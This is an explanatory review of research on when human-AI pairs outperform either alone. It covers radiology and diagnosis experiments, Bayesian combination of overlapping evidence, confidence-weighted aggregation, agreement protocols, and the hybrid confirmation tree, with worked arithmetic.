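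An agent built on a rival company's model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, rechecked 30 papers at each step. It agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full texts. The full-text disagreements arose because it could not open the papers. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in the 30 papers whose numbers it rechecked. The researchers also checked 30 papers at each step themselves, which they describe as a sanity check rather than a formal test.

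Those samples are small, so finding no errors in 30 papers is compatible with errors in as many as one paper in ten, or about 40 of the 420. Two AI models might also misread an experiment in the same way, in which case the second would miss the first one's mistake. Checking a few dozen abstracts gives only a rough estimate of how many suitable studies the agents missed.

Even so, the 2024 review, which people compiled by hand, found the same main result. Scattered copying errors would also be more likely to blur an average than to turn a gain into a loss. The moderator findings are less secure because they also depend on how the agents classified each experiment, such as what they counted as a division of labour.

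### How a weaker judge drags down a stronger one

Simple arithmetic can produce both main findings at once. Suppose a classifier reads 180 of 200 films correctly, and a radiologist working alone would read 140 correctly, with errors independent of the classifier's. She would correctly read 14 of the 20 films that the classifier gets wrong and misread 54 of the 180 that it gets right. So the two disagree on 68 films, and the classifier is right on 54 of them.

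Suppose the radiologist can now veto the classifier, and does so on a random half of their disagreements. She corrects 7 of its errors but overturns 27 of its correct readings, so the pair gets 160 films right. That is 20 more than she would get right alone, which is augmentation, but 20 fewer than the classifier would, so there is no synergy.

To avoid making the results worse, she would have to overrule the classifier almost four times as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Even if she corrected all 14 of the mistakes she could correct, wrongly overruling the classifier on 14 other films would cancel the benefit.

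She could also lose accuracy if she were the stronger partner. If she were right on 180 films and the classifier on 140, following its advice on a random half of the disagreements would also leave the pair on 160, below her own score. The gain of 0.46 in experiments where people were stronger therefore suggests that they chose well when to follow the advice. Thomas Malone, one of the three reviewers, explains the gain similarly in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, saying that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

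An experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, described in the 2024 review, fits Malone's explanation. It used two tasks with the same screen layout and participants from the same pool, and the AI was 73% accurate on each. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. They classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. The tasks differed in other ways too, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

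In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) analysed seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. In one study, 12 radiologists assessed knee injuries on MRI scans with a simulated AI. The radiologists' first answers were right 76% of the time, the AI's answers 80%, and the radiologists' final answers 77%.

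The radiologists and the AI disagreed in 507 of the 1,548 judgements. The radiologists kept their own answer in 440 of those, and were right 202 times and wrong 238 times. They would have got 36 more right by following the AI in those 440 cases. They also lost a net 10 correct answers by changing answers on which they and the AI had agreed.

Campagner and colleagues found synergy in three of the seven studies. The clinicians alone were at least slightly more accurate than the AI in all three and less accurate in the other four, as the 2024 review would lead us to expect. The researchers call the four failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Their own counts don't fit that description well, because clinicians in those four studies kept their first answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements. They kept at least 85% of the correct answers that the AI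 contradicted, but also most of their wrong ones.

### Two conditions for synergy

A pair can beat both partners only if two conditions hold:

- *The partners err on different cases.* If the person is wrong whenever the machine is, they can correct none of its mistakes.
- *Something can tell who is right.* This may be the person, a rule that compares how confident the two are, or a second person who breaks the tie, as in the hybrid confirmation tree.

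The knee radiologists and the AI made mistakes on different cases. Someone who picked the right answer every time they disagreed would have scored 95%, far higher than either scored alone, but the radiologists could not tell which answers to pick.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) compared groups of three online raters with the language model Claude Sonnet on 3,957 questions of the kind that come up in overseeing AI, such as whether a model is lying or an agent's plan is unsafe. The groups answered 62.5% correctly and the model 65.3%. Only the group was right on 12.7% of the questions, and only the model on 15.5%. Someone who always picked the correct answer when either the group or the model gave it would therefore have scored 78.0%.

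In 260 set-ups, Shi and colleagues tested rules that choose between a person's answer and a model's based on the confidence of each. These rules did far worse than a perfect chooser would. Even the best rule for each set-up, picked after seeing the results, scored on average 0.3 points below the better of the person and the model alone.

On questions that the model got wrong, raters who saw three candidate answers from the model before giving their own were right only 20.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% for unaided raters. Overall accuracy was nearly the same in both groups, because raters who saw the model's answers did better on questions that it got right. Their errors were also more like the model's, so they could correct fewer of its mistakes. The raters were not randomly assigned to conditions, so some of the difference may have other causes.

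In the same study, people could complement an AI model better than a second model could. The two models made more similar mistakes than a model and a group of people did. Always picking the better answer would have scored 74.9% when choosing between the two models, and 78% to 79% when choosing between people and either model.

People had less to add where they were much less accurate than the machine. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people and GPT-5-mini questions on science, facts, long documents and deception. The majority answer from a group of people was right 49.9% of the time, and the model was right 68.9% of the time. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Combining the answers by confidence raised accuracy by only 0.4 points, to 69.3%, because the model was about as confident when wrong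 as when right.

### Should people step aside?

One conclusion from this evidence is that people should leave a decision to the machine wherever it is stronger. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cite a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians scored 74% on diagnostic reasoning without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. They conclude that unstructured human review of a stronger system makes its results worse. They also cautioned in July 2026 that the 2024 review described mostly simple classifiers and might not apply to current systems. Three months later, *AutoAnalysis* largely answered that caution by finding the same pattern with generative AI.

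The averages overstate the case for letting one partner decide alone. The reviews compare each pair with whichever partner did better in the experiment, but a hospital has to know beforehand which one that will be. Picking the higher of two noisy scores afterward also slightly overstates the better partner's performance. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person who lowers average accuracy may still be worth including if they prevent a few very serious mistakes.

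The other conclusion is that researchers have mostly tested poor ways of combining people and AI. In the 2024 review, nearly every experiment left the final choice to the person, and few gave that person a chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the review's 74 papers and found that a typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with such feedback.

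With feedback, the average effect on synergy was +0.12, compared with −0.17 without it, although neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also gave explanations, at +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. People may need to see how cases turn out before they can tell a good explanation from a merely persuasive one.

This evidence is promising but not strong. None of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. In three studies with data on each case, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to side with a better-performing AI when they had useful signals to learn from. That reduces the losses from wrongly overruling the AI, but someone who only learns to agree with it can never outperform it. Feedback is also scarce in many real jobs. A radiologist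 may find out a year later, or never, whether a shadow was cancer, which puts them in much the same position as the participants who got no feedback.

Malone told MIT Sloan that giving up on collaboration would be the wrong lesson. Margondai and colleagues would also keep people involved, but in different work, such as specifying the task and handling exceptions. The evidence partly supports both views by showing that asking a weaker judge to approve or reject a stronger machine's answers, with no help in telling right answers from wrong ones, usually makes the answers worse.

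How much a better arrangement between person and machine could improve decisions depends on how often the machine is wrong. A person could add up to 35 percentage points of accuracy to a machine that is right 65% of the time, but only two points to one that is right 98% of the time. If that person caught every mistake the more accurate machine made but wrongly overruled it in three cases out of a hundred, the decisions would be less accurate than the machine's alone. As machines improve at a task, the case for keeping a person in each decision has to depend less on average accuracy and more on which errors the person prevents.

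## How should two conclusions drawn from the same data be combined?

A person can correct a machine's errors only by having information the machine lacks or by interpreting the same evidence better. Their evidence usually overlaps. For example, a doctor and a classifier may both use the same X-ray, but only the doctor knows what the patient complained of. A sound way to combine their conclusions counts the X-ray once, then adds the information available to only one of them.

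The arithmetic is simplest in odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. Odds of 1 to 1 mean a probability of 50%, and odds of 4 to 1 mean 80%. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a new piece of evidence:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the evidence is among people with the disease than among people without it. Evidence that is equally common in both groups has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the probability of disease.

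Suppose the doctor starts from even odds that the patient has the disease. The X-ray favours disease 4 to 1, and the patient's history, which only the doctor knows, counts 6 to 1 against it. If the X-ray and the history are related only through the disease, the odds of disease are 1 × 4 × 1/6, or 2 to 3, a probability of 40%. A doctor who treats only patients whose probability of disease is above 50% should not treat this one.

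Then the classifier's result arrives, and it also favours disease 4 to 1. The classifier has read the film correctly, but the doctor has already used the film. If she multiplies by 4 again, she gets 73% and treats a patient who is probably healthy. How far she should move depends on how much the classifier found that she had not:

| What the classifier's result adds to her own reading | Odds of disease | Probability |
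|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 × 1/6 = 0.67 | 40% |
| A little (likelihood ratio 1.5) | 4 × 1.5 × 1/6 = 1 | 50% |
| As much as a separate test (likelihood ratio 4) | 4 × 4 × 1/6 = 2.67 | 73% |

The last row would be correct if the classifier had read a different scan. The doctor cannot tell from its output which row applies. She would need to know how often disease is present when the classifier gives this result for patients whose films she has read the same way, and few doctors have ever seen that figure.

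### An experiment with 227 radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (first circulated in 2023, revised in August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues measured how professionals handle this problem. They recruited 227 radiologists, most through companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals, to assess past patients from Stanford. The AI was CheXpert, a classifier trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It used only the X-ray, and the researchers told the radiologists so.

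Every radiologist saw the X-ray. The researchers independently varied whether the radiologist also saw the AI's probabilities and whether they saw the clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), which made four conditions. Most participants assessed each patient once, but 33 assessed the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings, and 35 assessed 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. These repeated readings show how the same radiologist's estimate for the same patient changed when the AI's prediction was available.

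The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, as measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than one without it. The AI's AUC was 0.85. When the radiologists saw the AI's prediction, their estimates were 18.3% closer to it on average, but their accuracy did not improve significantly and they took about 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history did reduce their average error, by 4.0%, so it gave them useful information that the AI did not have.

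Seeing the AI's predictions did not change radiologists' accuracy on average, because gains on some cases offset losses on others. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and less accurate when its prediction was in the middle of the range. They also became less accurate on cases where, without the AI, they had been confident that nothing was wrong. Someone who reasons correctly cannot do worse on average by learning more, because they can always ignore the new information.

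### Why more information can make a decision worse

To find out what the radiologists were doing wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation that adapts Bayes' rule. Taking logarithms turns multiplying odds into adding:

log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own information)

For a perfect reasoner, b and d are both 1, and the likelihood ratio accounts for what the radiologist already knows. The equation allows for two kinds of mistake. If b is smaller than d, the radiologist shows automation neglect. If the radiologist uses the likelihood ratio that the AI's prediction would have if nobody had looked at the film yet, they make the error behind double counting, which the researchers call signal dependence neglect.

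The radiologists made both mistakes, giving the AI's prediction too little weight and ignoring its overlap with their own reading. The best-fitting version of the equation left out the overlap and had b at 0.26 and d at 0.88. With that value of b, a prediction that should multiply the odds by 4 multiplies them by only about 1.4. The doctor in the example would end at 50%, between the correct 40% and the 73% of full double counting, because her distrust of the AI partly offsets the effect of counting the film twice.

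Automation neglect alone does no harm. Suppose the correct response to the AI's prediction is to go from 70% down to 30%, and a radiologist who underweights it stops at 55%. They have gained less than they could have, but they have moved the right way. If they go far enough to cross the 50% line and change their decision, then the correct estimate has crossed it too. Giving the AI too much weight is more dangerous, because a radiologist who should stop at 55% may overshoot to 40% and change a decision that was right. (The proof that underweighting is harmless sets d at exactly 1, slightly above the estimate.)

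Ignoring the overlap can lead a radiologist to revise an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and the AI puts the probability at 30% for a particular film. Taken alone, that is evidence for the condition, since it is three times the base rate. But suppose the radiologist has already seen a suspicious shadow and put the probability at 50%, and that among films with both of those readings only 40% of patients have the condition. The AI's 30% is then weak evidence against the condition, and the radiologist should lower the estimate to 40%. A radiologist who ignores the overlap raises it instead, to 79% with full weight on the AI and to 59% with the weight of 0.26.

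Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the correct response and the naive one went in opposite directions in 22.5% of the readings. In those readings, seeing the AI's prediction increased the average error by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another 25.1%, where the naive response went in the right direction and was no larger than the correct one, the error fell by 0.095. In the remaining 52.4%, the radiologists could overshoot, and their error rose by 0.032. Weighted by frequency, the three changes nearly cancel out.

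The equation predicts the direction of these effects correctly but not their size. It predicts a reduction of 0.018, while the actual reduction was 0.095. The researchers also preregistered the main comparisons but not this part of the analysis. The harm from uncertain predictions is therefore better established than the explanation for it. A later fact-checking experiment suggests that people may give the AI low weight because they overrate their own information, rather than because they distrust the machine.

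When both sides have already used the same evidence, one remedy is to point the person to what the machine has missed. In *COMPLLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to read a text such as a radiology report and pick out only the findings that a machine's risk score does not already reflect. Training rewarded the model in proportion to how much a finding improved the best decision anyone could make from the score, so findings that merely repeated the score brought no reward. To check the method, they built scores that left out two known signs of fluid in the chest, so they knew what the model should find. They report that its output improved decisions in a study of content moderation, but for the medical version they only interviewed two doctors.

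### Next to the AI rather than with it

Agarwal and colleagues also worked out who should read each film, given how radiologists actually behave. For each level of the AI's prediction, they compared the AI alone, a radiologist alone, and a radiologist who could see the prediction. They valued the radiologist's time at $10 and tried a range of costs for a missed diagnosis.

The third option, a radiologist reading the film with the AI's prediction, was rarely the best. When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, seeing its prediction helped radiologists, but the AI alone did better. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists did better without its prediction. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area on the film, the best policy assigned nearly all films to the AI if a missed case cost less than about $100. If a missed case was very costly, the policy assigned 51% of the films to radiologists,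 mostly without the AI's prediction. Radiologists who reasoned perfectly would have used the prediction in most of the cases they read.

This is a calculation from recorded decisions, and no hospital has run the policy. It treats one finding at a time, but a real film may show several. Radiologists who knew that the AI had already removed the easy films might also read the rest differently. The conclusion also depends on the two mistakes persisting. If training could correct them, the researchers point out, many more patients would do best with an assisted radiologist.

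### When the right answer is a panel's opinion

In this experiment, "accurate" means in agreement with five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai hospital in New York. Each radiologist gave a probability for every finding, and the researchers counted a finding as present if the average exceeded 50%. They had little choice but to rely on expert judgment, because many chest conditions have no definitive test, and where one exists, doctors order it mainly for patients whose films already look suspicious.

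However, any errors the panel members share become part of the standard. If the AI detected a real tumour that all five experts overlooked, the scoring would count it as the AI's mistake. The panel also saw the clinical history, which may by itself have made participants who saw it more likely to agree with the panel. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis in several other ways, including with a lower threshold, with the other participants' opinions as the standard, and with only the cases on which the panel was clear. The pattern held each time, so borderline cases probably did not produce the result, but all of these checks still depend on radiologists' judgment.

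### Leaving the combination to a formula

The radiologists' own estimates contained information that the radiologists failed to combine with the AI's predictions. When Agarwal and colleagues combined a radiologist's unaided estimate with the AI's prediction using a statistical formula, the AUC was 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. In this approach, the person and the machine make their estimates separately, and neither has to evaluate the other's.

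Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, worked out when combining two conclusions improves accuracy. They distorted pictures to make them hard to recognise, then had 145 people and five image classifiers sort them into 16 categories, such as bear, oven and bicycle. Their method estimates how strongly each judge's scores favour the right category and how correlated two judges' scores are, and uses both estimates to find the most probable answer.

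The judges' scores are correlated if pictures that get a high score from one tend to get a high score from the other. The correlation was about 0.7 between two people and between 0.65 and 0.75 between two classifiers, but only about 0.4 between a person and a classifier. A person and a machine therefore repeat each other less than two people do. If s and t are the strengths of the two judges relative to their noise, and ρ is the correlation between them, the strength of the pair is

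r = √[(s² + t² − 2ρst) / (1 − ρ²)]

If a person and a machine are equally strong, with s and t both 1, the correlations that Steyvers and colleagues used for their predictions give the mixed pair a strength of 1.23, compared with 1.11 for two people and 1.08 for two machines. If the machine is only half as strong as the person, the mixed pair falls to 1.02, and a second person would be the better partner. By this formula, the mixed pair beats both alternatives only while the machine's strength is between about 0.8 and 1.4 times the person's. Steyvers and colleagues found a similarly narrow band in their data. Their test is stricter than synergy because it compares the mixed pair with two people or two machines, rather than with one person or one machine.

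Confidence ratings make the combined judgment more accurate. With the hardest pictures, a formula that used only the category each judge had chosen was right 63.6% of the time. A formula that also used how confident each judge was, and which categories each tended to confuse, was right 74.8% of the time. Asking people to rate their confidence as low, medium or high takes little effort, and Steyvers and colleagues found that it helped about as much as modelling the errors people make in each category.

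Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, replaced this model with a simpler one that takes seconds to run. For a choice between A and B, it is

log(odds of A) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Each x is one judge's confidence, positive if the judge chose A and negative if they chose B. The weights w are fitted together on past cases with known answers, which guards against double counting. If a machine only repeated a doctor's readings, the fitted weights would give the two combined no more influence than the doctor would have alone. This works without anyone having to identify the source of the overlap.

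Yáñez and colleagues tested teams whose members' choices were combined using their confidence ratings. Neuroscience experts and three versions of the language model Llama 2 read 100 summaries of neuroscience papers, each paired with a version in which GPT-4 had altered the results, and had to pick the original. The models were slightly more accurate than the experts, but adding an expert improved every team of models. When the researchers removed the confidence ratings and kept only the choices, teams with an expert no longer did reliably better than teams of models alone. On distorted pictures, removing the ratings made no difference to teams of people and classifiers, because the classifiers gave high confidence scores to nearly everything, so the scores carried little information.

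This helps explain why combining answers by confidence gained little or nothing in the studies by Shi, Christ and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues. A formula can choose between two judges only if its inputs differ between their right and wrong answers. Yáñez and colleagues also avoided the strongest models available, because when one partner is vastly better the other can add little, and today's models are far stronger than Llama 2.

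Agarwal and colleagues note that radiologists might report strategically once they know that a formula will use their answers. A doctor who expects the formula to discount her opinion could say 95% when she means 75%. If the formula's weights were fitted to honest answers, they would then be wrong.

### Mixed groups of doctors and AI models

A diagnosis usually involves more than two options. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) combined open-ended answers from doctors and language models on 2,133 written cases. The doctors had given 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses on an online platform for medical professionals. The researchers asked five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, to rank their five most probable diagnoses.

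A program first matched different names for the same disease. Each diagnosis then earned the full weight of the doctor or model that listed it if it came first on the list, half if it came second, a third if it came third, and so on. Each model's weight depended on its accuracy on a separate set of cases, and all doctors shared one weight. Suppose a doctor and a model each have a weight of 1. The doctor lists pneumonia and then a blood clot in the lung, and the model lists the clot and then heart failure. The clot gets 1.5 points, pneumonia 1 and heart failure 0.5, so the group's answer is the clot, which the doctor had ranked second.

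Four of the five models did better than the average doctor, and the five models combined beat 85% of doctors. Adding a single doctor still improved every model. A doctor gained more from adding one of the two best models than from adding another doctor, and even the one model that was less accurate than the average doctor generally helped a little.

This is because the doctors and the models often missed the correct diagnosis in different cases. Depending on the model, its list omitted the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, and an individual doctor identified it in 30% to 38% of those. Individual doctors missed it in 49% of cases, and the models identified it in 31% to 51% of those. Groups of five doctors identified it in 55% to 65% of the cases a model missed.

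Agreement is also more informative when the question is open-ended. On a yes-or-no question, two judges who are both wrong must give the same answer. The medical dictionary in this study contains more than 83,000 disorders, so doctors and models that were both wrong seldom named the same one, while correct answers matched. Models shared wrong answers with each other more often than with doctors, the same overlap problem as with the X-ray. Agreement among three models may therefore be little stronger evidence than one model's answer.

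Zöller and colleagues describe their gains as an upper limit on what clinics could expect, because editors chose the cases partly for their teaching value. The researchers also combined the answers afterward, so no doctor had to accept the group's answer. Adding doctors helped the best model least, and all five models are now old. To save doctors' time, the researchers suggest bringing in a second doctor as a tie-breaker only when the first doctor and the models disagree.

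### When nobody knows how good the machine is

All of these formulas need past cases with known answers. Someone has no such cases when asking a new model to forecast the result of an experiment that nobody has run. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, asked when such a person can be certain to benefit from the model's forecast.

If the person knew exactly how the model's forecasts relate to the truth, any new information in them would help. If they know only that the forecasts are related to the truth by at least some minimum amount, they need more. Byun and Wilder show that a rule guaranteed to help exists only if

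γ < δ × (share of the person's own signal that is error)

Here δ is the smallest covariance that the model's forecasts might have with the truth, and γ is the largest covariance that the person's errors might have with the model's. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. If δ is 0.3 and a third of the variation in the person's signal is error, γ has to stay below 0.1. When the errors tend to go in opposite directions, γ is negative and the condition always holds. When they tend to go in the same direction, meeting the condition requires a better model or a person with worse judgement, which Byun and Wilder see as a step towards automation rather than teamwork.

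In real forecasts of world events and social-science results, people and language models erred in the same direction. Telling a model to concentrate on factors that others may have missed reduced this overlap but did not reliably remove it. The guarantee is a cautious standard, and a person might well gain without one, but they could not know this until the results came in.

### Can two reasoners agree to disagree?

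A formula uses only one answer from each side, whereas people who disagree usually talk. In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that two reasoners who start from the same probabilities and update them by Bayes' rule cannot hold different estimates once those estimates are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end (*Aumann's theorem beyond ontology*, 2026). An ideal conversation between two such reasoners must therefore end in agreement.

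An estimate is itself evidence. If a doctor's estimate is 40% and an equally careful colleague with different information says 80%, the colleague must have seen something that points towards disease, and the doctor should raise the estimate. The colleague should lower theirs for the same reason. They can stop only when neither learns anything new from the other's estimate. Since both know which evidence they share, neither counts it twice.

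The assumptions are strict. Both sides must have given the same starting probability to every possible combination of symptoms, films and diseases, and both must calculate without error. A classifier trained on one hospital's films and a doctor trained at another do not share those starting probabilities. To learn from the classifier's number, the doctor must also be able to work out what evidence could have produced it.

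Agreement also doesn't guarantee a good answer. In *Collaborative Prediction*, Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025) give an example equivalent to asking whether two coins show different sides when Alice sees only one coin and Bob sees only the other. Each says 50%, so they agree at once, and repeating their estimates would add nothing. If they had told each other what they saw, they would have known the answer.

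In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) replaced Aumann's assumptions with a condition that can be checked against past cases. They imagine a doctor and a model who take turns stating the probability that a patient has a disease, and who learn the outcome after each case. Each side's estimates must be right on average across the cases in which it gave the same number in reply to the same number from the other. For example, when the model said 30% and the doctor answered 50%, half the patients must have the disease. The two sides don't need to start from the same beliefs or know how the other reaches its estimates.

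If both meet this condition over enough cases, their estimates will come within ε of each other in all but a fraction δ of cases, after at most 1/(ε²δ) messages. Their final estimates will also be more accurate than their initial ones. Scott Aaronson proved the same kind of limit for perfect reasoners in 2005. For agreement within 10 percentage points in 90% of cases, the limit is 1,000 messages. If they exchange only the action each thinks best, such as which test to order, the limit falls to 100, with a tolerance of 0.1 on a scale of how good the action is. Real conversations may end far sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

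An algorithm can make almost any model meet the condition, but the doctor has to meet it too. The radiologists Agarwal and colleagues studied would not have met it, because seeing an AI prediction between 20% and 60% raised their estimates on average, when correct reasoning would have lowered them. The method also needs the true outcome after each case, which radiologists often learn late or never.

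The 2025 paper by Collina and colleagues addresses the problem of the two coins by adding a further condition that whenever the combined information is useful, at least one side's information must be slightly useful by itself. Under this condition, they show that conversation pools what both sides know, up to the accuracy of the best model of a chosen type. Symptoms and X-rays usually meet the condition because each gives some information about the disease, but the coins do not. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) weakens the condition further for problems that two parties could solve by exchanging only a few bits of information.

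### Exchanging numbers or verdicts

Most machines that advise people can show either a probability or a verdict, and the choice affects how much the person and the machine can learn from each other. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) constructed a problem in which this choice decides the outcome. In one case, Alice holds two clues, and Bob holds one that she needs to interpret her second. Alice uses her first clue and says the probability is 70%. Bob hears this, applies his own clue and says 55%. Alice can tell from the drop what Bob's clue was, so she can now use her second clue, and she arrives at 45%, which makes "no" the right decision.

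If they exchange only verdicts, Alice says yes at 70% and Bob says yes at 55%. Alice learns nothing from Bob's yes, because he would have said it whatever his clue was. She never gets to use her second clue, and they agree on the wrong answer. With these numbers, that happens in a quarter of cases.

Shi and colleagues then gave pairs of language models different partial views of a maze and had them choose moves together. Asking the models to state probabilities was often no better than having them exchange moves, because the probabilities were biased. Models may be overconfident, or may drift towards whatever their partner has just said. Correcting the probabilities using past results improved the pairs' decisions with every model tested. The same correction could in principle work on a doctor's probabilities, since it needs only a record of earlier estimates and outcomes, but all of these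 conversations were between AI models.

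## What happens when the person and the machine disagree?

Few workplaces give a person and a machine time to exchange estimates until they agree. A dermatologist might think a mole is harmless when a classifier labels it cancer. Berger and colleagues compared two ways of settling such a disagreement. In the advisor arrangement, the dermatologist sees the classifier's answer and either keeps the original diagnosis or switches. In the hybrid confirmation tree, a second dermatologist decides.

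Berger and colleagues reanalysed 10 datasets containing more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths seen during a colonoscopy, spotting deepfake videos and fake hotel reviews, and predicting rearrest. Nobody in these studies used the tree, so the researchers simulated it by pairing people who had judged the same case without advice and treating the second person in each pair as the tie-breaker.

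The tree was more accurate than advised people in all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by about 4.5 points overall. The difference came from the third of cases in which the first person and the AI disagreed:

| When person and AI disagreed | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cases | 21% | 13% |
| Advised person ended with the right answer | 34% | 80% |
| Independent second person gave the right answer | 71% | 47% |

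People who received the AI's advice mostly kept their first answer. This protected them when the AI was wrong, but they also rejected two-thirds of its good corrections, which were more common than its bad ones. The second person, who had no earlier answer to defend and did not know what the AI had said, agreed with the AI far more often.

In every 100 cases, at these rates, advised people would get about 18 of the disagreements right and the tree about 21. Always following the AI would also get 21 right. On average, the tree mainly recovered what people lost by refusing good advice. The 34% and 80% are partly estimates, because in four datasets different people worked with and without advice, and Berger and colleagues had to infer how many had switched by comparing the two groups.

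### The arithmetic of the two arrangements

Let p be the person's accuracy and m the AI's. When the two disagree, let h be the rate at which the person follows right advice and f the rate at which they follow wrong advice. If people never change an answer that the AI agrees with, then

accuracy with advice = pm + p(1 − m)(1 − f) + (1 − p)mh

The first term covers cases that both get right. The second covers cases in which only the person is right and resists the advice, and the third covers cases in which only the AI is right and the person switches. In the tree, a second person with the same accuracy p settles the disagreements:

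accuracy of the tree = pm + p(1 − m)p + (1 − p)mp

Suppose the person is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, and the person follows 34% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice. In 100 cases, the numbers of correct final answers are:

| Who is right at first | Cases | Person with advice | Tree | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 56 | 56.0 | 56.0 | 56 |
| Only the person | 14 | 11.2 | 9.8 | 0 |
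| Only the AI | 24 | 8.2 | 16.8 | 24 |
| Neither | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **75.4** | **82.6** | **80** |

The advised person is more accurate than they would be alone but less accurate than the AI. The tree is more accurate than both because it overrules the AI only when two people have separately contradicted it. If two people are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they are right in about 84% of the cases on which they agree, which makes their shared answer more reliable than that of an AI with 80% accuracy. If the AI were right 90% of the time, the tree would be right only 87% of the time, and the organisation would lose accuracy by using it.

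The 82.6% score depends on the two people and the AI making errors independently. In the real data, the second person was right only 47% of the time when the AI had wrongly contradicted the first, probably because cases the AI gets wrong are often hard for people too. Using the observed rates of 71% and 47% in the example lowers the tree's score to about 80%, the same as the AI's.

### What the tree costs and where it loses

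The tree adds a second person whenever the first disagrees with the AI, so the average number of people per case is one plus the rate of disagreement, or 1.38 in the example. In the 10 datasets, this rate ranged from 20% among expert colonoscopists to 49% for hotel reviews.

The tree requires more human work than a single advised doctor but less than a panel. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares it with a majority vote in which two people judge every case and a third breaks ties. If each person is right 70% of the time, that vote needs an average of 2.42 people per case and is right 78% of the time. In six real datasets, the tree was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than the vote and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. An organisation that already uses double reading could therefore save work by switching to the tree.

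In all six datasets, though, the tree was less accurate than the AI alone, even for predicting rearrest, where the AI was only slightly better than people. In five of the six, people's answers were more alike than their accuracy would explain, and more like each other's than like the machine's. If two doctors learned the same misleading rule, the second doctor's vote adds little information to the first, and giving both votes full weight partly counts the same evidence twice.

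How well the tree works also depends on the skill of the second person, who breaks the tie. People judging hotel reviews were right only 51% of the time, so their tie-breaks were close to coin tosses. When the AI came with explanations or a statement of its accuracy, the tree did worse than the advisor arrangement in three of 16 comparisons, all of them using those reviews. In the studies where the same people worked with and without advice, Berger and colleagues found that the first person did 1 to 3 points worse with a tie-breaker from the least accurate third than with AI advice, but 6 to 17 points better with one from the most accurate third. A hospital could therefore have junior doctors judge every case and send a senior colleague only those where they and the AI disagree.

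Neither arrangement catches a mistake that the first person and the AI both make. In the example this happens in six cases in 100, and in the tree no one checks those cases again.

A hospital can adjust which errors the tree makes by moving the machine's threshold for flagging a mole as cancer. At the lowest setting the machine flags every mole, so two dermatologists must both call a mole harmless to clear it. At the highest setting it flags none, so both must call the mole cancer before anyone acts. Raising the threshold therefore reduces needless biopsies but increases missed cancers. A panel of people is harder to adjust, because it is difficult to train people to strike a chosen balance of errors, and they apply it inconsistently.

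### Two faults that need different remedies

An advised person can do badly by accepting too little advice or by accepting the wrong advice. To separate these, Berger and colleagues turned the rates h and f into the two traits of signal detection theory. The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. Then

discrimination: d′ = z(h) − z(f)

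response bias: c = −½[z(h) + z(f)]

Someone who can't tell right advice from wrong has a d′ of 0. A positive c means a tendency to reject advice. With h at 34% and f at 20%, d′ is 0.43 and c is 0.63, so the person can tell right advice from wrong to some extent but tends to reject both.

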